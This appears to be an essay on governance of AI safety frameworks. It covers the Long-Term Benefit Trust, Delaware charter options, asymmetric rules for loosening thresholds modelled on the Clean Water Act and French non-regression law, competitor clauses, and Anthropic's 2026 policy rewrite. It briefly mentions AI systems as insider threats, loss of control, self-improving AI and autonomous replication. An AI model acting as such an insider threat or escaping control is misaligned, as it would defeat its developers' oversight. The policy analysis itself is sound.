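The trustees are capable, but they may lack the expertise to judge a change that depends on, for example, how well a laboratory exercise predicts someone's ability to make a weapon. They could defer to Anthropic's experts and make their consent a formality, or refuse whatever they did not understand and block corrections. Independent technical advice would reduce both problems. The trust can already request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic could extend that right to proposed amendments at little cost.

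The legal form of the requirement matters as much as its wording. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts are reluctant to let one board restrict the next. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that would have limited a newly elected board's authority for six months. It held that such a limit must be set out in the company's charter, its founding legal document. A consent clause in a voluntary policy would probably not stop a later board from repealing it.

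A clause in the charter would be much stronger, because the board cannot amend the charter without a stockholder vote. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on amendments that would damage its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of its class. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that the charter already gives the trust advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The charter could also require the trust's consent, not just notice, before the company loosens its safety policy.

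A contract might be easier. Since 2024, Delaware has allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without someone's consent. The trust holds a share, so Anthropic could sign such a contract with it, and the trustees could sue if the board acted without their consent. The contract should cover withdrawing the policy as well as amending it.

### What the trust's board seats add

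Anthropic could reply that the trust does not need a veto, because it elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The trust could choose people who care about safety and replace any who approve a reckless change. This is real power, and no other stockholder can take those four seats. When the trust began in 2023, it had the right to elect a smaller number of directors that would increase gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

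But the directors the trust elects do not take orders from it. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. A director could honestly conclude that a looser threshold strikes the right balance even if every trustee disagreed.

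Removing directors is also a poor way to object to one amendment. It happens after the change has taken effect and does not restore the old threshold. It would probably cause a public crisis, as the dismissal at OpenAI did, so trustees will hesitate to do it over a change to a footnote. A veto leaves the existing rule in place and nobody loses a job, so it is easier to use against the small changes that gradually loosen a threshold.

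The trust also has a majority only when all the seats are full. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the trust had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by other stockholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive would normally break a tie. He is also one of the two people who propose changes to the safety policy, so he could have proposed a loosening and then cast the deciding vote for it, even if all the trust's directors opposed it. Anthropic adopted the July version of its policy during this vacancy. Nobody has suggested that the vote was close, but the trust had in effect given up its majority for months by failing to appoint a replacement.

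### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing did not alter the clause on policy changes, and the trust kept its right to elect four directors. Zinner adds that one of the four appointments needs additional approval, so the trust's control of its majority is not quite complete.

The founders gained the most formal power. The new charter gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, enough to elect the other three directors. Before the listing, one of those three directors represented preferred shareholders. The public buyers have almost no say, and Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.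 In a dispute among the founders about how much to give up for safety, the public investors could therefore decide who gets the three seats.

This is a stronger defence than most listed companies have against investors who want looser thresholds, but it offers no protection if the founders want them too. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which weakens the financial motive, but each owned about 240 million ordinary shares before the listing, worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83.

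Commercial pressure can also reach a board without votes. A falling share price makes it harder to keep employees who receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 (Zinner takes both figures from the final prospectus). The listing raised more than enough cash to cover that first year. After that, Anthropic will need a lot of revenue from new models. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

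A stock market listing adds one kind of outside enforcement. Shareholders can sue a public company for misleading them about something important, which could include whether it follows its own safety policy. The threat of a lawsuit discourages Anthropic from quietly ignoring a threshold. It does much less to discourage the board from openly voting to loosen one, and might even encourage such a vote, because a looser threshold is easier to comply with.

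When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it mentioned a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's own powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees vote on certain limited matters through a special class of shares, which Anthropic issues to them but not to the founders.

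Some power to override the trust is reasonable, because trustees who appoint their own successors could otherwise become incompetent or extreme with nobody able to stop them. Involving employees is also better than leaving the decision to the founders, since many employees joined the company because of its stated mission. But employees who own stock can also be tempted by financial gain, and OpenAI's employees helped defeat its board in 2023. If Anthropic gave the trust a right of consent over its thresholds, the founders and employees should not be able to use the override to force through a particular amendment. One way to prevent this would be to let an override take effect only after the dispute that prompted it has ended, with the old threshold staying in force until then.

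## Making loosening harder than tightening

An asymmetric rule makes a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten, so that people who can block a looser threshold cannot block a stricter one as easily. For example, a board of seven might need only four votes to tighten a threshold immediately, but six votes, a waiting period and the trustees' consent to loosen one.

The more harmful it is to wrongly loosen a threshold than to wrongly keep it, the more evidence the rule should require for loosening. Suppose that wrongly loosening a threshold does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. If *p* is the probability that the looser threshold is safe, loosening has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*) and refusing has an expected harm of *p*. Loosening is better only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, the board should tighten a threshold once the chance that it is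 unsafe exceeds about 9%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, both figures would be 50% and a symmetric rule would be best.

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and it should be lower for some thresholds, because a filter that refuses to help vaccine researchers can also lead to deaths. Drafters should make a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten only if they can explain why wrongly loosening it would be worse than wrongly tightening it.

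### The instruments

The simplest way to make loosening harder is to require more votes for it than for tightening, but this can let a majority adopt a threshold that a larger majority later can't remove. If tightening takes four directors' votes and loosening takes six, four directors could adopt a badly designed threshold in the week after an accident, and five who regretted it a year later could not remove it.

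The amendment rule should put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to loosen a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the old threshold then stays until they have shown that the new one is safe enough. Without this burden, a developer can argue that nobody has shown the looser threshold to be dangerous, which will usually be true until something goes wrong. The rule should also specify what counts as proof, such as test results on the models that the change would affect.

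A waiting period gives critics time to look for errors, and directors may see the proposal differently once the release they were worried about has passed.

Reasons for a change are most useful if they are published before the waiting period begins. California requires developers to publish changes but lets them do so after the changes take effect, which is too late. The published explanation should include the old and new wording, the evidence, any dissent on the board, and what the change will save the developer.

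The remaining tool is review by an outsider who gains nothing from the change. A reviewer who owns no shares in the company still has a reason to approve if they hope for another contract next year. It would help if the trustees chose the reviewer and the company paid a fixed fee whatever the reviewer concluded. The reviewer's job can be limited to judging whether the evidence supports the change.

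### The Clean Water Act's anti-backsliding rule

American water law has a rule that makes pollution limits harder to loosen than to tighten. Factories and sewage works need a permit that limits how much pollution they may discharge into rivers and lakes. A permit lasts at most five years, so dischargers regularly get a chance to ask for a laxer limit. In 1987, Congress added section 402(o) to the Clean Water Act to prevent what it called backsliding.

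The section, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2018), restricts the loosening of two kinds of limits. The first kind is set case by case by the official who writes the permit, when no national guideline exists for an industry. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later issues a laxer guideline, officials cannot loosen the discharger's limit to match. The second kind protects the quality of a particular river. If the river does not meet its quality standard, a looser limit must still ensure that the river will meet the standard, unless the state formally gives up the use of the river that the standard protects. If the river already meets its standard, the change must respect the state's policy against degrading clean water.

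Section 402(o) also lists exceptions, most of which have a rough equivalent in AI oversight.

| Ground for loosening a discharge limit | Rough equivalent for an AI threshold |
|---|---|
| The discharger has substantially altered its facility | The developer has withdrawn the model from sensitive uses |
| New information would have justified a laxer limit at the start | A better trial shows that a test overstated the danger |
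| The official made a technical mistake or misread the law | The drafters miscalculated a figure |
| Events beyond the discharger's control leave no reasonable remedy | A sudden shortage of a component makes a safeguard impossible |
| The discharger installed and properly ran the required equipment but still missed the limit | The developer built the required safeguard, but it falls short of the standard |

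Another exception covers permits that officials have modified under certain other sections of the Act. Even when an exception applies, a loosened limit may not be laxer than the national guidelines in force at the time or cause the water to violate its quality standard.

The exception for new information usefully excludes "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods". EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) gives the example of a sewage works that has been breaking its limit on faecal bacteria. The state relaxes the rule behind the limit, and the works asks for a matching change, but its limit cannot be relaxed as long as the river fails its quality standard. A similar restriction would stop an AI developer from rewriting its testing guidance and then citing the new guidance as evidence that a threshold is too strict.

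Copying the restriction word for word would be a mistake, though, because a better test method can produce real evidence, as the trial in the earlier laboratory example did. A developer should be able to rely on a new method's findings about a model, as long as it also publishes the same model's results under the old method.

In another of EPA's examples, a factory has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100, and asks for the limit to be raised to 100. The river is failing its standard, but new modelling shows that it would meet the standard if the factory kept to 75, so the official may raise the limit to 75 and no further. AI developers amending their own thresholds could likewise ask how much loosening the evidence supports, and not just whether it supports any.

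The last exception in the table would be dangerous in a safety framework. It lets an official relax a limit to the level a discharger has achieved, if the discharger has made a proper effort to meet the limit. That may be reasonable for a pollutant that does gradual damage. But under the same exception, a developer that tried and failed to secure its model against insiders could lower its security standard to whatever it had achieved, just when the failure showed that the model was at risk.

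### How the rule has performed

Officials have still relaxed some limits under the rule. Chakraborti and McConnell (2012), in *Does Ambient Water Quality Affect the Stringency of Regulations?*, studied permits for 100 plants in Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania from 1990 to 2004. When dissolved oxygen in the water fell by 1 milligram per litre, officials lowered the plants' limits on oxygen-consuming pollution by 5 milligrams per litre. They relaxed the limits where the water improved.

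It is much harder to say whether the rule has prevented bad loosenings. It applied nationwide throughout those years, so there was no comparable group of plants without it. The limits might have followed water quality just as closely if Congress had never passed section 402(o).

Part of the flexibility comes from how EPA reads the law. In *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, Elder, who directed EPA's permits office, told regional officials that a discharger had to satisfy either the conditions on water quality or one of the listed exceptions, but did not have to satisfy both. Elder had considered requiring both and thought this contradicted the statute. As a result, a discharger that cannot rely on a revised regulation under one set of conditions may be able to rely on it under the other. Making exceptions alternatives weakens the protection because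 a discharger needs to meet only the easiest one.

Loosenings under the rule can at least be challenged in court. *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* (2021) concerned a New Mexico permit that dropped earlier limits on the concentration of pollutants and raised the limit on the total mass of nitrogen. The judges upheld the permit under one of the rule's exceptions because EPA had reasonably relied on a 2016 state report about how much pollution the water could take. The landowners who objected had already challenged that report in state court and lost. They were able to contest the evidence twice before judges with no stake in the permit, whereas someone who doubts the evidence for a change in an AI company's policy can usually only write about it.

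### Deciding which way a change points

People who want to avoid an asymmetric rule can argue that their change is not a loosening. A sewage works in Medford, Oregon, had a 2011 permit that prohibited it from contributing to any violation of the river's quality standards. The renewed permit omitted this clause but required the works to cut nitrogen by 75% and phosphorus by 80% from current levels between April and October. An environmental group argued that dropping the clause was backsliding.

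In *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. Department of Environmental Quality* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that removing an old clause from a permit did not count as backsliding, because officials had no power to impose the clause in the first place. The court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a permit cannot make its holder responsible for the overall quality of the water.

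The new permit was much stricter about the two nutrients feeding algae in the river. It was probably looser about problems that nobody had thought to set a numeric limit for, which the old clause would have covered. In *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits*, Stoel Rives, the law firm that represented the city, advises other permit holders to look for similar clauses in their own permits and raise them with regulators. A ruling that one change is not a loosening can therefore lead to many more changes like it.

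The direction of a change is often unclear in AI frameworks too. Of the eleven changes to Anthropic's policy in the earlier table, three were mixed and a fourth was only probably looser.

A reviewer with no stake in the outcome could classify each proposed change by applying the old and new wording to a set of real and hypothetical models and listing the cases in which the developer would have to do less. One such case would make the change a loosening, even if the rules became stricter in other cases. The developer could then split the change so that the stricter parts took effect at once. If the reviewer could not tell whether a change would let the developer do less, it should count as a loosening.

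This approach would slow down some improvements. When a developer replaces a poor test with a better one, the new test will often clear a model that the old one would have flagged, so the replacement would have to go through the full procedure. In the meantime, the developer could run both tests and act on the stricter result.

### Appliance standards and the non-regression principle

The United States has a similar rule for appliance efficiency standards, which has recently come under heavy political pressure. The Department of Energy may tighten a standard but may not weaken it, but in May 2025 it proposed withdrawing several. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the department argued, among other things, that the rule protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, which would leave the department free to undo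 anything it had tightened itself. This seems to conflict with an earlier federal appeals court ruling that the department cannot weaken a standard once it has published it.

The rule does not bind Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) lists three tightened standards that Congress revoked in 2025, for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. Likewise, a company's board is not bound by its own asymmetric rule if it can repeal that rule by simple majority.

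Opponents of strict standards can also make tightening harder. In July 2026, the department proposed requiring each new standard to save a minimum amount of energy. The Congressional Research Service calculated that an earlier minimum, which the department adopted in 2020 and never used, would have stopped 14 of the 26 standards issued from 2013 to 2017. Those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved, so there is a case for such a minimum. But anyone who protects a safety framework against loosening should give the same protection to the clause that makes tightening easy.

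Environmental lawyers have a more general version of the idea, the non-regression principle, which allows governments to strengthen environmental protection but not to weaken it. France put the principle into its environmental code in 2016. The code requires constant improvement in light of current scientific and technical knowledge, which leaves some room for corrections. In 2017, France's highest administrative court used the principle to annul parts of a government decree that had exempted some kinds of project from environmental assessment.

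The French principle is part of an ordinary statute, so parliament can override it. In 2020, parliament allowed sugar beet growers to use neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides it had banned because they harm bees. The Constitutional Council upheld this exception, which applied only to that crop and was set to end in July 2023. In 2025, the council struck down a broader exception without these limits, ruling that it violated the environmental charter in the French constitution.

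The 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom bars each side from weakening its environmental protection below a fixed baseline, the level in place at the end of 2020, in a way that affects trade or investment between them. A government that later goes beyond that level can return to it without violating this clause, which makes trying stricter rules less risky. The EU's AI Act also restricts loosening, by letting the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if overall protection does not fall.

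### What delay can do

Sweden protects its constitution mainly through delay. To amend it, parliament must adopt the same text twice by simple majority, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. Garoupa and Botelho rate Sweden low both for procedural hurdles and for limits on what an amendment may contain. In 2023, a parliamentary committee concluded that the protection was too weak and recommended requiring a two-thirds majority at the second vote.

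In American states, Dixon and Holden found that requiring a legislature to pass an amendment twice had no statistically significant effect on how many amendments succeeded, whereas moving from a simple majority to two thirds clearly reduced the number. A second vote may still be useful, because the delay should stop only proposals that lose their appeal between votes, and there may be few of those.

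A waiting period can stop a firm from loosening a threshold for an immediate gain that is smaller than the later harm. Suppose loosening the threshold would gain the firm 10 now but cause it a harm of 12 later. The firm counts anything that happens now in full and multiplies everything in the future by 0.7. If the change takes effect today, the firm compares a gain of 10 with a harm of 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, so it loosens the threshold. If the change can take effect only after a waiting period, the gain is in the future too, so the firm compares 10 × 0.7 = 7 with 8.4 and leaves the threshold alone.

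With a harm of 12, the firm accepts an immediate change if the gain is above 8.4, but accepts a delayed one only if the gain is above 12. The waiting period therefore stops changes with gains between 8.4 and 12, all of which do more harm than good. A correction with a gain of 15 still passes, although it takes effect later. A supermajority requirement cannot separate good proposals from bad ones as precisely.

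The result depends on present bias, a particular kind of impatience. A firm without it might multiply gains and harms by 0.7 for each period of waiting. Suppose the harm comes one period after the gain. Without a delay, this firm compares a gain of 10 with a harm of 12 × 0.7 = 8.4. With a delay of one period, it compares 10 × 0.7 = 7 with 12 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 5.88. The gain is larger in both cases, so the firm loosens the threshold with or without the delay.

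If the firm votes only on the day the change takes effect, the gain is immediate again and the firm will choose to loosen. A company that copies Sweden's two votes should therefore require a change to pass both. The first vote, held in advance, stops impulsive changes, and the second lets directors cancel a change that new evidence has undermined. A simple majority should not be able to waive the waiting period, because directors would be most likely to waive it when they were most tempted to loosen.

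Delay does not help if the harm falls mainly on other people. If the firm bears only half of the harm of 12, it weighs a gain of 10 against a discounted harm of 4.2 today, or 7 against 4.2 after a delay, and loosens either way. An AI developer may bear much less than half, as in the earlier example of the $100 million safeguard. A waiting period can correct for impatience, but someone without a stake in the company still has to represent the public.

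Delay also doesn't help much against lasting pressure, such as a constant need for revenue. And a company can propose a loosening months before a release, so that the waiting period is over by the time the model is ready. The delay would still help in that case, because the directors would vote before the temptation was strongest and critics would have the same months to respond. Even a 30-day wait would have been longer than OpenAI's 27-day Astra episode.

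Urgent danger is a better reason to avoid delay. Tightening should never have to wait, but loosening can be urgent too, for example if a model's filters block requests from researchers during an epidemic. A slow procedure can delay urgent changes, as happened in Sweden. After a terrorist attack in Stockholm in 2017, the government wanted to criminalise participation in terrorist organisations, but the constitution's protection of free association prevented this. An amendment took effect only in January 2023, although the election required to amend the constitution accounts for just part of that time.

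A company can provide for emergencies with a temporary exemption that covers one named use, requires the outside reviewer's agreement and ends automatically after, say, 30 days. Renewing the exemption should require the full procedure, because otherwise the emergency route would become the normal one.

### Correcting a threshold that is too strict

Critics of asymmetric rules worry most about lock-in. If tightening is easy and loosening is hard, a threshold tightened by mistake will tend to stay too tight. *Antibacksliding*, an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, warns dischargers that they may be agreeing to limits they cannot reasonably meet and that nobody is allowed to relax.

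This fear can also make thresholds laxer from the start. Dixon cites the political scientist Christopher Manfredi's point that legislators may be more cautious about an amendment that would be extremely difficult to reverse. Dischargers have a similar reason to contest a new limit immediately. Elder explains that the anti-backsliding rule does not apply to a limit on hold during an appeal, so a discharger that appeals early may still get a laxer one.

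How much this matters depends on how long a correction takes. Suppose a strict threshold does 10 units of good a year for five years if it is right, and 10 units of harm a year until somebody corrects it if it is wrong. If a correction takes one year, the threshold is worth adopting as long as it is more than 17% likely to be right (50*p* > 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability that the threshold is right). If a correction takes two years, the figure rises to 29%. If nobody can ever correct the threshold, so that the harm lasts all five years, it rises to 50%. A procedure that slows corrections a little will therefore deter few worthwhile thresholds, but one that blocks them will deter many.

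A new threshold is easier to adopt if it is provisional at first. For a trial year, a simple majority of the board could tighten or loosen it to correct mistakes, after publishing reasons. The full amendment procedure would then apply automatically. This would have suited Anthropic's early trigger for autonomous replication, which was partly a stopgap. A developer could try to keep its thresholds provisional forever, so the rule should not allow extensions. It should also apply the full procedure as soon as a model comes close to the threshold, even during the trial year.

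Scheduled reviews help with older thresholds. The Department of Energy must review each appliance standard within six years, and again within three years if it decides to leave the standard unchanged. But outsiders can petition only for stricter standards, and in 2019 a congressional hearing drew attention to 16 overdue reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI developer should review its thresholds at least once a year and consider both tightening and loosening them, so that people who think a threshold is too strict get fair consideration. If it misses the deadline, its thresholds should stay in force, and it should not be able to loosen any until it finishes the review.

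Expiry dates are a worse solution, at least for the thresholds themselves, because a threshold that lapses unless the board renews it gives the advantage to whoever wants to remove it. On a board that requires six votes out of seven to loosen a threshold, four directors could remove one by refusing to renew it. In 2025, President Trump directed American agencies to attach conditional expiry dates to certain regulations, and the Department of Energy cited this order when it announced plans to cut back appliance standards.

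It makes more sense to put the expiry date on the loosening, as the French parliament did for sugar beet. A board could try a looser threshold for one year, after which the old one would return unless the directors reviewed the year's evidence and voted to keep the looser one. Because a mistake would last only a year, they could reasonably accept less certainty than the 91% in the first example. But this works only if the harm is reversible. If a developer relaxes its security for a year and somebody steals the model, restoring the old standard will not get the model back.

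## Exceptions triggered by competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its requirements when a rival has weaker ones. This can undo much of the protection an asymmetric amendment rule provides, because using an existing exception does not require an amendment. The extra votes, waiting period and trustees' consent do not apply unless the drafters extend them to the exception.

### How the clauses widened

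Anthropic's 2023 framework had a very narrow exception, which a merely careless competitor would not have triggered. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

A footnote in the second version, published in October 2024, made the exception much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic promised that it would then also press the US government to regulate the risk. The exception no longer required a looming disaster, as it had in 2023, but only a competitor with a similar model and weaker safeguards, which is fairly common in this industry.

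OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Rundown AI noted in September 2026 that the framework still allowed such adjustments.

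The public announcement is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because outsiders can see whether it has happened. The others depend on OpenAI's own judgement, often about facts it can't check. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current framework, says companies find it very hard to know what safeguards their competitors have, especially for models that are still in training or used only internally.

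METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested a more demanding version of this exception in 2023. A developer using it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Few executives would sign such a statement just to release a product a month earlier. By contrast, OpenAI has to announce an adjustment but can describe it as harmless.

### The case for a competitor clause

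The usual argument is that developers face a collective-action problem, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Suppose two developers choose between strict and lax safeguards. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 8, counting profit and safety together. If both are lax, each gets 4. If only one is lax, it wins most of the customers and gets 10, while the strict one gets 2. Each developer does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 8.

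A competitor clause can improve this outcome by working as a threat. If each developer promises to stay strict only as long as the other does, one that cuts its safeguards will soon face a lax rival and get 4 instead of 10. Staying strict and getting 8 is then the better choice. But the threat works only on a developer that believes it and would lose something if its rivals became lax. A new company with few customers may gain from being lax whether or not its rivals are.

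Another argument is that a rival's weak safeguards can make a developer's own nearly useless if terrorists can get the same help from the rival's model. If 90% of would-be attackers would switch to that model, the developer's filter does only a tenth of the good it used to do, but it still frustrates the biologists whose questions it refuses.

This argument is reasonable for misuse but very weak for accidents. The risk that a competitor loses control of its model does not reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its own, so each developer's precautions remain as useful as before. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all three of its risk areas, including AI that improves itself. A better clause would apply only to misuse, and only where the rival's model is available and about as capable.

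The third argument, which Anthropic relies on most, is that if a careful developer slows down and others do not, the least careful ones take the lead, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do useful safety research. This argument is hard to assess with the earlier test of erosion, which ignores a developer's own losses, because Anthropic says that its lead over rivals benefits everyone. Anthropic may be right, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and they cannot all be the most careful. One of Karnofsky's critics added that "cautious" describes how a company behaves. If a cautious developer matches the pace of an incautious one, it is hard to say in what sense it is still cautious.

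### How clauses lower everyone's safeguards

Even if every developer follows its clause exactly, the clauses together can remove most of the industry's protection. Suppose three firms have safeguards at levels 10, 8 and 4, and each may drop to one level above the laxest firm. The first two drop to 5. A new firm then enters the market at level 1, and all three drop to 2. Every firm that used its clause stayed more protective than the rival it was responding to, as OpenAI's fourth condition requires.

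Suppose a firm at level 10 has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and each level below that adds 0.1 percentage points. The chance that at least one firm causes a disaster in a given year is roughly the sum of the firms' individual chances.

| Stage | Safeguard levels | Combined yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 8, 4 | 1.1% |
| Two firms use their clauses | 5, 5, 4 | 1.9% |
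| A lax firm enters | 5, 5, 4, 1 | 2.9% |
| All three older firms use their clauses | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3.7% |

The older firms add more risk by using their exception clauses in response to the new firm (1.6 percentage points) than the new firm adds itself (1 point).

OpenAI's third condition might not prevent this. In the last step, no firm adds more than 0.3 points to a total risk of 2.9%, or about a tenth, so each could honestly say that its own adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. This is the problem of small steps again, but the steps are spread across several companies, so a fixed baseline at one of them would not reveal the total.

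The safeguards may also stay low after the reason for lowering them is gone. If the new firm went bankrupt, nothing would make the others return to 10, 8 and 4, and each could point out that its remaining rivals were at 2.

Drafters can limit the damage by setting a floor. If no firm could drop below half its original level, the older firms would end at 5, 4 and 2, and the combined chance would be 3.2% instead of 3.7%. The clause should also make each reduction expire after a few months unless the developer shows that the rival's model is still available and still poorly protected. A developer should not be able to cite a reduction that a rival made under a competitor clause, because otherwise two firms can keep making reductions in response to each other.

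### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic never publicly used its 2024 exception and instead rewrote the framework on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 leaves out this promise. Williams and Freund think it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining commitments.

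Anthropic kept its commitment to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do, but turned the stricter safeguards for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it had promised to write an "affirmative case", a full argument that it had made the risks acceptable, before going ahead with a model that could replace a junior researcher. It now recommends that every developer produce a similar argument, at a higher capability level, but does not promise to do so alone.

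Anthropic replaced the old promise with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says that it will openly grade its progress on the goals, but that they are not hard commitments. They include keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for insider threats, both human and AI.

The rewrite also reversed the role of competitors. Under the old framework, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards, and this uncertainty, which used to be a reason to keep strict safeguards, is now a reason not to adopt them.

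One clause in Version 3.0 can instead strengthen safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. With firms at 10, 8 and 4, a clause like this raises the lower two. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy it. However, better safeguards usually cost more, so the cost condition weakens the clause.

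### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. A model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, yet no one could show whether it was dangerous. Second, it had expected governments to act as the risks became clearer, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

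Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, because the text would have looked unchanged and outsiders would have found the weakening much harder to notice.

Karnofsky gave a longer explanation in a personal post the same day. He thought the framework had worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, it had pushed many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on filters against weapons misuse, and he doubted the filters would otherwise have become so robust. He thought it had worked badly when the goals were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years.

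He did not think such a pause would be wise. He argued that some competitors would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that it would make Anthropic look alarmist in the political climate of the time. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doubted that anyone could define them in advance. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies, and wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one.

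Many readers had understood Anthropic's policy as a promise. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of it, and that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the requirement to stop when the danger was too great. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

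The 2024 exception was public, so a careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. A company should not rely on a footnote after a generous reading of its policy has helped it recruit or win public trust.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive on closer reading. They worried most that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without its promise to pause. A company that breaks such a promise can expect a scandal, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then goes ahead will get much less attention. But they discounted this loss, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Of the three options they saw for the company, they preferred dropping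 the promise openly and offering something in return over keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise and allowed exceptions only with the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after publishing its reasons. Karnofsky considered a related option, drafting the new policy but holding it back until Anthropic needed the exception. He thought this would not have been obviously wrong, but leaned against it. One advantage of the timing he chose is that Anthropic changed the rule before any model had reached the stricter levels, so it was not changing the rule to allow a particular release.

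### Do costly thresholds discourage honesty?

Anthropic argues that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company will avoid admitting that it has crossed it. This argument about incentives deserves a separate test, because a developer could use it against almost any strict rule.

A developer is more likely to admit that its model has crossed a threshold if admission costs it less. Suppose admission would cost $2 billion in delayed sales, while silence carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost $5 billion. Silence then has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the developer keeps quiet. If admission led only to extra reports costing $100 million, the developer would admit the crossing.

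But making concealment riskier can also produce honesty, without weakening the consequence or giving up the safeguards. If outside evaluators raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 50%, silence would cost $2.5 billion in expectation, and the developer would admit the truth with the strict rule still in place. Anthropic chose instead to reduce what a developer loses by being honest.

Events in 2026 give the claim some support. In November, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The consequence under version 3.0 is mild, since Anthropic only has to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic also made the declaration earlier than it had to. Zinner quotes the company as saying that it based the finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before the declaration,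 Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

This is consistent with companies being more candid when crossing a threshold requires little of them, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's models were far more capable in November than in February. The company was also about to sell shares, and it made the statement in its prospectus, where leaving out an important fact can lead to lawsuits.

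Other cases count against a strong version of the claim. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it could not rule out that a model needed them, although they were expensive and the evidence was ambiguous. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra might have reached its Critical level, although this meant pausing some of the work on the model. Both companies accepted costs they could have tried to argue away. (Anthropic had, admittedly, narrowed its security standard a week before activating it.)

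Developers have sometimes been honest when honesty meant weeks of delay or a large engineering project. Nobody has tested whether they would be honest if it meant years of delay, which Karnofsky feared the next thresholds would require.

### The pauses of 2026

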